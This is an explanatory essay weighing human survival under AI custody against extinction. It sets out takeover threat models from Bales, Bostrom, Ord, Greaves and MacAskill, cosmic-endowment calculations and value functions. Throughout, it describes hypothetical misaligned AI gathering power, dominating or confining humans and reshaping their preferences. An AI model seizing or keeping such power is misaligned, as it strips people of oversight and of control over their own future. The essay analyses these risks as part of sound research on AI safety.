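# Human survival under AI custody compared with extinction

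## What would AI custody be, and why do some call it a catastrophe?

AI custody is a lasting condition in which humans survive but artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold all decisive power over them and over the future. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss it as one possible result of building machines more capable than people, alongside human extinction and a future that humans continue to direct. The idea goes back at least half a century. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Minsky warned that if computers ever got control, humans might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." He also expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person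 within three to eight years, which was far too soon. But his warning already contained the modern idea that people could stay alive while machines decided whether and how they lived.

The reasoning behind the worry has become more explicit since then. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) reconstructs the argument, which starts from the possibility that AI systems will come to outperform humans in more and more domains, outnumber them, and run military and economic systems. Some of these systems will plausibly pursue goals, and they would tend to gather power because money, resources and technology help with almost any goal. If they are misaligned, meaning that their goals are neither what their makers intended nor what humans would endorse, nobody can assume that they will use this power for human good. Bales, a philosopher, doubts that AI will seek power insatiably but thinks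 the possibility deserves analysis. Informed estimates of how likely humans are to survive a takeover differ widely, and how bad survival would be is a separate question.

### What humans would lose

Bales starts from two ordinary senses of power. One person has power *over* another to the extent that the first can get the second to do things the second would not otherwise do. Power *to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and Bales focuses on the capacity to build a flourishing life. An AI could gain a great deal of power *to* without taking anything from humans, just as a researcher who cures cancer can get rich while improving other people's health. The existence of very capable AI therefore does not by itself reduce human power.

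Three kinds of loss could follow, however: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Bales defines domination as an AI having illegitimate power over humans, meaning the ability to control them, whether or not it uses that ability. The power must be illegitimate because a basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions, with the team's consent and for its good, has power over the players without disempowering them. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to find food and shelter, form friendships and make a meaningful life. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss, as a species, of any influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, whether through a democratic vote or a single human dictator.

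Custody always involves disenfranchisement, because humans do not hold the decisive power over the future. It also always involves domination in at least a minimal sense, because people are subject to a power that they cannot control and that could interfere with their choices, even if it never does. It need not involve incapacitation. Bales points out that an AI might direct human labour by paying for it, and might protect itself by keeping a small number of dangerous technologies out of human hands, much as governments already do. Neither would necessarily make anyone's daily life worse. This makes custody hard to judge, and Bales mostly does not try to judge it.

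An AI could hold humans in custody whatever its motives. It could be misaligned or a benevolent steward, meaning an AI that aims at what is good for humans or at what they would want on reflection.

### Where custody begins and ends

People depended on machines long before AI custody was a prospect. Darrach noted in 1970 that the American telephone and power grids, airlines, mail and food distribution would face breakdown if someone disconnected their computers. Minsky compared switching off a system that runs an economy to cutting off its food supply. Yet people who depend on such systems can still redesign or replace them, though doing so is slow and expensive. Dependence becomes custody when AI systems can change the arrangement and no human or group of humans still can.

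AI custody could come about without a coup. Bales distinguishes takeover, in which AI systems seize power, from a world that AI has made too complex for humans to understand and steer. Custody depends on who ends up with power, so a gradual handover would qualify as well as a sudden seizure. A human dictatorship enforced by obedient AI would not qualify, because a human would still be in charge, even though most people would be just as powerless.

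The word "lasting" excludes temporary loss of control. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) distinguishes "endurable" disasters, which the victims can recover from or cope with, from "terminal" ones, which kill them or permanently cripple their prospects. A Nazi-style world empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but endurable in this sense. AI control might also be temporary. Bales imagines a system that disempowers humans only while they threaten it or have useful labour to offer, and then leaves them alone.

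People living under AI custody could have strong evidence soon after it began that it would last, but not proof. Greaves (2023) makes a similar point in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* about a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with the help of AI. An observer speaking shortly afterwards could not know for certain that the regime was permanent.

The line between custody and extinction is mostly clear. Both would permanently disempower humanity, meaning that it would irreversibly lose the ability to shape its own future, but under custody there would be survivors. Two cases blur the line. In the first, a takeover might kill most people and spare the rest, and a fair account of that outcome would include the deaths as well as the survivors' lives. In the second, suggested by a participant in the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 essay on the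 internet forum LessWrong, a sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone die and later rebuild humanity from genetic data and internet archives. The species would then be in custody even though everyone now alive had died.

### Four versions

Custody covers conditions so different that a single verdict on all of them would mean little. Four fixed cases span most of the range.

In the managed reserve, the AI keeps a small human population in a bounded place and decides how many people there are, where they live and which tools they may have. This is the closest scenario to Minsky's idea of humans kept as pets. People here suffer all three losses Bales describes, though they may be well fed and healthy.

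In the comfortable Earth scenario, the whole population survives. The AI runs the economy and the main institutions, cures diseases and supplies more than anyone needs, but nobody may settle or use anything beyond the planet. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason to take such a pleasant outcome seriously. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of processes that extract something from them, but a technologically mature AI would have nothing to extract from humans. It would be limited by matter and energy, not by the quality of what it can build. Once it had set aside some resources for humans, it could therefore give them a very good life within that allotment without giving up much more. But humans could not keep growing, because a fixed share of matter limits how far any mind can develop and how long a civilisation can last.

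The essay acknowledges that its argument needs an AI that cares about humans at least slightly. One reader called this balance very fragile, because humans would die out if the AI valued them a little less, and it would share real power with them if it valued them a little more. This objection is mainly about how likely the comfortable Earth is. The case can still be used to test what people would be missing besides comfort.

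On the self-governing Earth, humans keep their own laws, elections and markets. The AI enforces a few limits, such as a ban on building rival AI systems, and decides everything that happens beyond the planet. Humans might be incapacitated only slightly or not at all. They would still be dominated, since the AI could end the arrangement whenever it chose, and they would have no say over nearly all of the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use.

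In the altered population, unlike the other three, the AI changes the people and not just their circumstances. It might use persuasion, drugs, genetic engineering or selective breeding until humans want whatever suits it. Bales mentions a mild form of this, in which AI systems shape human beliefs and preferences and so steer civilisation indirectly. He does not count that as disenfranchisement, because humans still exert influence, but he thinks it raises similar issues. The altered people's wellbeing would also be hard to measure, because they might sincerely report a contentment that the AI had produced.

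### Why some definitions put custody beside extinction

The claim that custody would be a catastrophe usually rests on the concept of existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002 by defining an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of this definition can apply even if humans survive.

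Bostrom sorted such disasters into four groups. In "bangs", intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In "crunches", human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, a condition far beyond present human limits. In "shrieks", some form of posthumanity arises but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In "whimpers", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things that humans value. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far beyond human intellect, under both bangs and shrieks. It causes a bang if it annihilates humankind, for example by turning the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem, and a shriek if it takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given.

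In 2013 Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* replaced these groups with four classes based on technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive capacity and control over nature that is feasible. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never gets there. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them. Custody has no class of its own and could fall into any of the last three. An AI that froze all development would cause permanent stagnation. One that built a mature civilisation around worthless goals and kept humans in a small part of it would fit flawed realisation. If humans reached maturity safely and lost control afterwards,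 that would be subsequent ruination.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives a simpler scheme. Humanity can lose its potential through extinction, through an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or through an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation stays intact but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The managed reserve easily fits the description of a dystopia. Ord's reasoning also applies to a comfortable Earth, even though it does not look terrible. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a passage in which Ord argues that merely locking in the present state of the world would count as an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds that state. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who does not suffer at the time but may have lost most of what life could have held.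 Ord keeps the thresholds for lost potential vague, requiring only that the greater part is gone and very little remains.

Grouping outcomes as terminal does not rank them. For a single person, Bostrom's examples of terminal outcomes include death, permanent severe brain damage and a lifetime prison sentence. Few people would conclude that a prisoner serving life is as badly off as someone who is dead, or that all prisons are alike.

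A little arithmetic shows how wide the class is. One of the definitions Greaves considers counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value is the difference between the future going ahead and humanity going extinct at once, painlessly. Let D be the value of a future that humans direct, E the value of extinction and C the value of custody. The fraction lost is then

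(D − C) / (D − E).

Extinction scores 1. Suppose, using invented figures, that E is 0 and D is 1,000,000. A pleasant custody worth 1,000 then scores 0.999, and a miserable custody worth −1,000 scores 1.001. Both are existential catastrophes by any reasonable threshold, and both score almost the same as extinction, even though the pleasant custody is better than extinction and the miserable one is worse.

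The fraction also makes sense only if D is greater than E, meaning that early extinction would be a loss. Greaves grants that some ethical views deny that it would be very bad, or bad at all, but for simplicity assumes that it would be enormously bad. Greaves then defines an existential catastrophe as anything nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. Under that definition, people have to compare custody with extinction before they can call it an existential catastrophe. People who reject the assumption need another benchmark, and Greaves expects many of them still to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. For them, survival under the wrong ruler could be worse than extinction.

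### Three comparisons

Disputes about custody often confuse three questions. One is whether custody is better or worse than extinction, meaning whether the value of custody (C) is above or below the value of extinction (E). The answer depends largely on how the survivors live and whether their lives add value to the world. It matters to anyone who must choose between reducing the chance that an AI kills everyone and reducing some other danger.

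To compare custody with a future that humans direct, we look at the gap between D and C. Even the self-governing Earth may compare very badly, because the result depends so much on what humans would otherwise have achieved. But humans might direct their future towards war, cruelty or waste, and each such failure would lower D and narrow the gap.

The third comparison, with the world today, is perhaps the easiest to think of, but it isn't part of the fraction. Someone who hears of a planet without disease or poverty may find it attractive compared with present conditions. They could be right, and the outcome could still be a catastrophe in Ord's sense, just as a child denied an education may be perfectly happy but lose much of their potential. Today's world is also an unstable basis for comparison. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) distinguish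 a "status quo trajectory", in which civilisation stays broadly as it is into the distant future, from trajectories of catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space, and they judge that the status quo is unlikely to last that long. People also disagree about how good today's world is. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that 68 billion animals were slaughtered for food in 2012, and they note that if animal suffering counts, the total value of the present world may be below zero.

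## How much of what humanity could achieve would be left?

How good a future directed by humans could be depends partly on how much of the universe they could reach. That region is enormous but finite, because nothing travels faster than light and space is expanding. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates its limits under the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy of constant density makes the expansion accelerate. A signal leaving Earth today at light speed could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, and humans can never affect anything farther away than that. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those that astronomers can observe.

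The sphere is also shrinking, by about three galaxies a year. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that such delays lose many potential lives. But a year's delay loses only one part in 5 billion of the galaxies, and Ord thinks waiting would be worthwhile if it made the venture even slightly safer. A million years of delay would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and 10 billion years about 80%. After some 150 billion years, travellers could no longer leave the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, including the Milky Way, that gravity holds together.

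Spacecraft could reach fewer galaxies than light could. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated that self-copying probes launched once and left to coast could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%. The last figure is about a fifth of Ord's, partly because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe and partly because they count only bright galaxies.

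In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, machines would take Mercury apart over about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. Each probe would carry a 30-gram device able to build copies of itself from local material, and launching the whole fleet would take at most six hours of the Sun's output. With a far more conservative 500-ton device, the launch would take as much as 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still brief on a cosmic scale. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually copy anything found in nature and automate any task. Their figures are therefore estimates of what known physics seems to allow, and nobody has built any of the machines.

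Bostrom has estimated how many lives these resources could support. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, he supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each person lives a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. He puts the number for the reachable universe at about 10³⁵ biological lives, or 10⁵⁸ if the people are digital minds.

### How firm are the limits?

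The standard model may be wrong about the expansion. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives a formula that shows why this matters. A traveller who leaves now at speed v can reach galaxies whose present distance is at most

d = ∫ v / a(t) dt,

where the integral runs from today into the endless future and a(t) is the scale of space at time t relative to today. As space stretches, each further year of travel covers less of the distance as measured now. If the stretching becomes exponential, as the standard model predicts, those yearly gains shrink so quickly that d levels off.

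Recent surveys of galaxies and exploding stars have raised doubts that dark energy is constant. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) cites evidence at 4.2 standard deviations that it changes over time, though more data are needed to check this. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) describes three possible fates. Dark energy could regain its strength and eventually tear the universe apart. It could fade towards zero while staying positive, in which case a(t) would grow roughly as t^(2/3) and the integral above would have no upper limit, so a traveller with enough time could reach any galaxy. Or it could turn negative, and the universe would collapse after a finite time. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, finds a 93.8% probability of a negative minimum, and so of eventual collapse, in one simple model with particular data and starting assumptions.

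Other civilisations could also take some of the endowment. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that almost any plausible sighting of an expanding civilisation, even a very distant one, would mean some limit on humanity's expansion. Nobody has sighted one. The size of the endowment is therefore uncertain, perhaps by a large factor, but an Earth-bound humanity would have a tiny part of it on any of these estimates.

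### The share of an Earth-bound humanity

In the comfortable Earth scenario, humans may use nothing beyond the planet. Starlight is a convenient measure of what they would have, because almost any activity needs energy. Earth catches sunlight over a disc of radius r, the planet's own radius, while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of radius d, Earth's distance from the Sun. Earth therefore catches a fraction (r / 2d)² of the light, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

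Suppose that humans could otherwise have settled 4 billion galaxies, close to Armstrong and Sandberg's highest figure, with 100 billion stars each. That makes 4 × 10²⁰ stars. If all of them were like the Sun, the share left to humans would be

(4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) / (4 × 10²⁰) ≈ 10⁻³⁰.

Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so this is only a rough figure. Ord's estimates provide a check, with 2 × 10¹⁷ watts for the sunlight reaching Earth and 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts for all the stars in the affectable universe, a ratio of 5 × 10⁻³⁰. Both calculations ignore how long the power would last. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so Earth's share would be lower if the planet became uninhabitable after a billion years.

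Other measures give very different shares. By Bostrom's estimates, Earth's 10¹⁶ lives are 10⁻¹⁹ of the biological lives the universe could support and 10⁻⁴² of the digital ones. Those two fractions differ by far more than any estimates of how many galaxies are within reach. But the difference hardly matters to someone who thinks value is proportional to lives or energy, because all of these shares are practically zero.

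### Three ways to score the same world

Resources are only a means to whatever makes a future good, so we must next decide how value grows with them. R is the amount of resources humans have, measured in Earth shares, where one Earth share is the sunlight Earth receives. R is 1 for the comfortable Earth and about 10³⁰ for the full endowment. Each score below is the value of the comfortable Earth divided by the value of the full endowment, with extinction valued at zero.

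If value is linear, every Earth share adds as much as the one before, and the comfortable Earth scores 10⁻³⁰.

If value grows as log(1 + R), where R is resources measured in Earth shares, each doubling of 1 + R adds the same amount of value. Going from nothing to one Earth share is one doubling, and going from nothing to the full endowment takes about a hundred, so the comfortable Earth has about 1% of the full endowment's value.

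If value is bounded, it approaches a ceiling as resources grow. A simple example is R / (R + K), where R is a civilisation's resources in Earth shares and K is the number of Earth shares that gets it halfway to the ceiling. With K = 10, humans would need ten times Earth's sunlight to achieve half of what is worth achieving, and the comfortable Earth scores 1/11, or 9%. With K = 0.1, a tenth of Earth's sunlight would be enough for half, and the score is 91%.

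The following table repeats the calculation for the much smaller endowments humans would have had if they could never have left the solar system or the Milky Way, or could have launched probes only at half the speed of light.

| What humans could otherwise have used | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded, K = 10 | Bounded, K = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2% | 9% | 91% |
| The Milky Way | 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.5% | 9% | 91% |
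| 116 million galaxies | 4 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 4 billion galaxies | 10⁻³⁰ | 1.0% | 9% | 91% |

Removing every star except the Sun raises the logarithmic score from 1% to about 3% and leaves the bounded scores unchanged. The linear score changes by a factor of more than 10²⁰ but is negligible in every row. But changing the value function can turn a nearly total loss into a minor one. With K = 0.1, the comfortable Earth would not be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, because humanity would keep most of its potential.

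The logarithmic score also depends on the unit used to measure R. The 1 in log(1 + R) stands for one unit, here one Earth share. Humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts, which Ord puts at 10,000 times less than the planet's full capacity. If current use is the unit instead, the comfortable Earth has R = 10⁴, the full endowment has R = 10³⁴, and the comfortable Earth's score rises from 1% to about 12%, although its resources are the same.

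None of these functions distinguishes the comfortable Earth from the self-governing Earth, because they measure only the resources available to humans, and both Earths have the same sunlight. They don't account for who makes the decisions.

### Is value proportional to resources?

The case for linear value starts from the separateness of lives. It is hard to see why a good life on one planet should be worth less because someone else is living well in another galaxy. Distance strengthens the case. According to Ord, a traveller at light speed could get at most halfway to the edge of the affectable universe and still return. That range covers only an eighth of the volume, so settlers in the rest could never come home. A civilisation on this scale would consist of many societies that had lost contact with one another, and people in one would gain or lose nothing from the existence of most of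 the others.

One person can benefit only so much. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that humans can live only so long, feel so much joy and have so many children, however rich they are. But the population can keep growing after individual benefits have levelled off. Digital minds would take few resources to copy and maintain, and twice as much hardware could run roughly twice as many of them. Whether value levels off therefore depends on whether adding people makes the future better, or whether the future improves only when a given group of people benefits more. Views on which unborn people do not count favour the idea that only benefits to a given group matter.

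Some philosophers take a middle position. On "variable value" views, extra lives improve the world, but each adds less than the one before. This looks like a way to avoid linear value, yet *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that the escape can fail. One of its theorems concerns average utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the highest average wellbeing. Suppose that Z beings whom nobody's choice affects have average wellbeing c, and that humans add X lives with wellbeing w. The overall average becomes

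c + X(w − c) / (Z + X).

As long as X is tiny compared with Z, doubling X almost doubles the improvement. Each new life then counts in proportion to how far it is above the background average, much as on a linear view. A variable value view gives nearly the same result once the background is so large that only the average matters, not the number of lives.

The theorem applies here only if the background is much larger than the 10³⁵ or more lives at stake, so it would probably have to include life elsewhere. Ord reports that cosmologists expect galaxies to continue far beyond any region humans could affect, perhaps without end. A background of that size is therefore possible, but nobody has found life elsewhere. Someone could also avoid the theorem by holding that humanity's own achievement, such as its art or its understanding of nature, levels off regardless of how many beings exist elsewhere.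 A thousandth galaxy of people might then add little to what the first 999 had already produced.

The most uncomfortable consequence of linear value is that it can favour almost certain extinction over a comfortable Earth. Suppose humans could give up a guaranteed comfortable Earth for a gamble in which they get the whole endowment with probability p and otherwise die out painlessly. Extinction scores 0 and the endowment scores 1, so the gamble's expected score is p. Anyone who maximises expected value should take the gamble whenever p is higher than the score of the comfortable Earth. That means any chance above 1% with the logarithmic function, and above 9% or 91% with the bounded functions. With linear value, a chance of one in 10²⁹ is enough.

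This resembles the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a coin-tossing game whose expected prize is infinite, though hardly anyone would pay much to play. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) recounts Menger's 1967 argument that the only solution is an upper limit on utility, the measure of how good outcomes are for the player. It also describes a possible biological basis for such a limit, which is that nerve cells can fire only so fast, so sensations must level off. The biological argument seems weaker to me here.

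The same source mentions that people's feelings also level off as the number of deaths in a disaster rises, but few would conclude that the later deaths matter less. Martin objected in 2008 that any particular ceiling is subjective and would differ greatly between people. The choice between K = 10 and K = 0.1 has this problem, because K can't be derived from physics or economics.

Defenders of linear value can also keep that assumption and reject expected-value reasoning. They can consistently believe that 10³⁰ Earths would be 10³⁰ times as good as one and still refuse to stake everyone's survival on a minute chance of getting them. The gamble counts against combining the two assumptions, and people can reject either one. But they can't easily treat 10⁻³⁰ as the obvious score for custody just because the astronomy behind it is fairly solid.

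### What a well-disposed AI would still take

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the essay behind the comfortable Earth scenario, treats the lost endowment as the one harm that even a well-disposed AI would impose. Removing other harms would take few of the AI's resources, but giving humans more matter would leave less for its own aims. In the discussion below the essay, its author calls permanent disempowerment the "sole privileged malus", meaning the only penalty that a superintelligence could not lift without giving up something real.

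A fixed allotment would limit how much minds could grow, and distance would limit them further. Only so much matter fits around one star, and the parts of a mind spread over several stars would take years to communicate. But the allotment need not be a planet. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* allows that humanity's descendants might exist as a small share of the computing throughout the reachable universe.

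One reader of the essay asked why intelligent beings should always want more, when many wisdom traditions recommend balance and detachment. Another replied that those who wanted less would probably lose out to those who wanted more. Even if those who wanted more did end up with the galaxies, it wouldn't follow that having them would make anyone's future better. Someone who holds the bounded view with K = 0.1 can accept the whole argument about matter and still conclude that the one remaining harm is fairly small.

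The argument for leaving humans Earth may also apply to the Milky Way. One galaxy is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of an endowment of 4 billion galaxies, which is close to the fraction of the Sun's light that Earth catches. An AI willing to leave Earth its sunlight while it controlled only the solar system would therefore give up a similar proportion by later leaving humans the Milky Way. On Ord's figures, it would lose three galaxies by setting out a year late. Having the Milky Way instead of only Earth would raise humanity's logarithmic score from 1% to about 68%, though its linear score would still be negligible.

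The lost endowment is probably not the only harm. The essay assumes that the AI makes humans harmless, perhaps by denying them direct access to the physical world. More matter would not restore that access, so people could have vast resources and still have no say over the arrangement.

### Dividing the endowment

Shulman and Bostrom show that a division of resources might look good from several points of view even if humans get very little. They compare three policies for dividing resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans can. Policy A gives everything to humans, policy B gives everything to the super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives the super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

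A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, would rank B first but find C about 99.99% as good. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human perspective, C may be more than 90% as desirable as A, because 0.01% of such wealth is still vastly more than humans have today. They therefore think that, before anyone knows who will hold power, it is attractive to make C more likely and both A and B less likely. Doing so would hedge against moral error and could reduce conflict.

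In the worked example, 0.01% of the endowment is 400,000 galaxies, or about 10²⁶ Earth shares. This scores 87% on the logarithmic value function above and almost 100% on both bounded ones. It scores only 0.01% on the linear function, so anyone who cared only about humanity's share and valued it linearly would consider C a very bad trade.

But policy C is a poor model for the comfortable Earth, which would leave humans with about 10²⁶ times less than policy C would. Only someone with a bounded view and a low K could think the two almost equally good. The total utilitarian's approval also depends on the AI's share going to minds that live well, and a misaligned AI might use that share for something worthless.

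Shulman and Bostrom think such a bargain would be harder to keep than to describe. Humans would have to rely on institutions to protect them indefinitely, even though faster and more capable minds would greatly outnumber them. One suggestion is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, but designing beings to consent to others' privileges raises its own moral problem. If the digital minds could end the arrangement whenever they liked, humans would still be living under a form of custody, even with a generous share of the galaxies.

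### Nearly everything lost, a great deal gained

If a billion people at a time lived comfortably on Earth under AI custody for a billion years, there would be the 10¹⁶ lives Bostrom estimates, about 100,000 times the number of people who have lived so far. Someone who values every additional life equally should regard custody as a loss of almost everything compared with humanity's full potential, but an immense gain over extinction, provided the lives are worth living.

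Bostrom's 2013 paper uses the same 10¹⁶ lives to argue for reducing existential risk. On this conservative figure, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, since 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸. The calculation applies to extinction, but a comfortable life on Earth under AI custody could preserve all of those lives. The argument that such custody would be almost as bad as extinction therefore depends on the much larger estimates for the rest of the universe.

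Those larger numbers matter most when people have to choose between projects. Suppose one project would turn ten percentage points of extinction risk into a comfortable Earth, and another would turn some extinction risk into a future in which humans direct the whole endowment. If value is linear, the second project would match the first by shifting the odds by only one part in 10³¹. If value is logarithmic, it would have to shift them by about a tenth of a percentage point. With the bounded functions, it would have to shift them by 0.9 points if K is 10 and by about nine points if K is 0.1.

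## Does it matter what the AI does with the rest of the universe?

These calculations all give extinction a value of zero, which assumes that nothing of value could exist once humans were gone. Whether that assumption is right depends partly on what causes the extinction. An AI that wiped out humanity would probably build a growing civilisation, just as it would if it kept humans in custody. A pandemic or an asteroid would leave no AI behind, and the universe might stay empty.

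"Extinction" can therefore mean extinction by AI or extinction by disaster. Humans die out in both, but what happens elsewhere may be very different.

| Outcome | Value for humans | Value elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | H (the survivors' lives) | A (the AI civilisation) |
| Extinction by AI | 0 | A (the AI civilisation) |
| Extinction by disaster | 0 | R (whatever replaces humanity, perhaps nothing) |

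Custody is better than AI-caused extinction by H, because A appears in both rows and cancels out. It is better than disaster-caused extinction by H + A − R. The table leaves out the victims' suffering and early deaths, which count against both kinds of extinction.

What the AI does with the rest of the universe matters to someone deciding whether to risk a war that might kill everyone in order to stop a takeover, because they are comparing custody with extinction by disaster. Someone trying to make a future AI more likely to spare people can ignore the rest of the universe, because they are comparing custody with extinction by AI.

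The cancellation is exact only if the AI would do the same things elsewhere whether or not it spared humans. Sparing them would use so few of its resources that the result would hardly change. But an AI that spares people may have different goals from one that kills them. If it has picked up some human concern for other minds, its civilisation might be better too. Sparing humans is only weak evidence of this. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a hypothetical misaligned AI that conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas, while it creates a future of almost no value.

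### Would the universe stay empty?

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that something else might well take humanity's place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he says that if a disaster killed all humans but spared most other mammals, it is more than 50% likely that another species would develop high intelligence and rebuild civilisation during the hundreds of millions of years that Earth remains habitable. If none did, or if the disaster killed all life on Earth, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%.

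If both chances are 50%, the probability that nobody replaces humanity is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Preventing the disaster therefore raises the chance of a civilisation here from 75% to 100%, rather than from zero. If the replacements would be as good as humans, saving humanity is worth 75% less than it first appears. MacAskill gives this figure as an example.

A replacement civilisation might also be better or worse than a human one. Let q be the value of a replacement civilisation divided by the value of a human one. The long-term benefit of human survival, as a share of the value of a human civilisation, is then 1 − 0.75q. This is 62.5% if q is one half and zero if q is 4/3. If q is higher than 4/3, human survival makes the long-term future worse.

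A new species that started late could still reach most of the galaxies that are reachable now. On Ord's figures, a delay of 500 million years would put roughly a tenth of them out of reach.

These probabilities are one philosopher's judgments about events with almost no track record. As far as anyone knows, only one species on Earth has ever built a technological civilisation, and nobody has seen any aliens. The value of q is just as uncertain. *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, a post on LessWrong, starts from a "Mediocrity Principle", under which we should expect human and alien civilisations to produce similar value unless we have information that distinguishes them. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* lists reasons to depart from this in either direction. Humans seem unusually compassionate compared with other animals on Earth, and they are more likely than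 aliens to carry out human values. But a human civilisation might cause more suffering than others would.

### Why takeover is a question of quality

People who worry about the far future often treat extinction as a special case. They argue that nobody can predict whether a change in laws or values today will make civilisation better in a million years, but that preventing extinction will probably improve the far future because some civilisation is better than none. MacAskill points out that this reasoning gives no long-term grounds for preventing an AI takeover, because the AI would probably build a civilisation whether it ruled humans or killed them. Anyone who thinks the takeover would be bad in the long run must believe that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one.

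*Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that people who think only extinction has lasting effects should try to maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. But that aim would not lead them to work on making AI share human goals, because a civilisation built by AI would still be of human origin, even if the AI had killed every human.

MacAskill suspects that most readers expect an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason why they could justify that opinion but not one about whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future. Someone could reply that any two futures run by humans would resemble each other far more than either would resemble a future run by AI. MacAskill answers that human futures probably also differ enormously in value. If he is right, an AI civilisation might be worse than the best human futures but better than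 many others.

### The argument that value is fragile

The best-known case for setting A close to zero is *Value is Fragile* (2009), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit, reliably and in detail, both human morals and the standards by which people revise them.

Yudkowsky's argument rests on imagined minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find a single excellent experience and replay it forever. Another might produce the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether it had discovered anything or helped anyone. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, so there might be nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this last mind is possible. He claims that there is more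 than one value whose loss alone could ruin the future, but he does not claim this of every value.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent machine might not see endless repetition as pointless, because it is pointless only to a mind that already dislikes repetition. Humans evolved a desire for novelty for its own sake, but most possible goal-seekers would explore only enough to find a good option and then keep using it.

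The main objection is that judging the AI's use of the universe by human values is parochial, because a galaxy of strange beings who value their own pursuits might be wonderful even if no human could understand it. Yudkowsky says he would welcome such a galaxy, but that wanting one is itself a human value. A machine that maximizes paperclips has no reason to create varied, conscious, curious beings, so somebody who wants them to exist has to make that happen.

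*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paperclip-maker is a stereotype. Its author believes, partly because of a Twitter poll, that this stereotype explains much of the pessimism about AI civilisations. People tend to assume that an AI will have alien or random goals unless somebody makes extraordinary efforts to prevent it. But present AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their goals may be distorted versions of human ones.

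This weakens the case for paperclips, but the problem remains because all three of Yudkowsky's imagined minds have goals that are only nearly right. The outcome depends on how large the effects of a small error in goals would become once an AI had a universe to work with. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of helpfulness might behave much like a helpful one in ordinary situations. If it searched every possible arrangement of matter for the one that scored highest on its own standard, it would be more likely to find something that people would not recognise as helpful. Nobody has shown how large the error must be, or how strongly the AI must optimise, before most of the value is lost.

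### Could an AI civilisation be good by accident?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom the same post quotes, was less certain in 2018. He guessed that an unaligned AI pursuing its own goals would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one, but said further thought might lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

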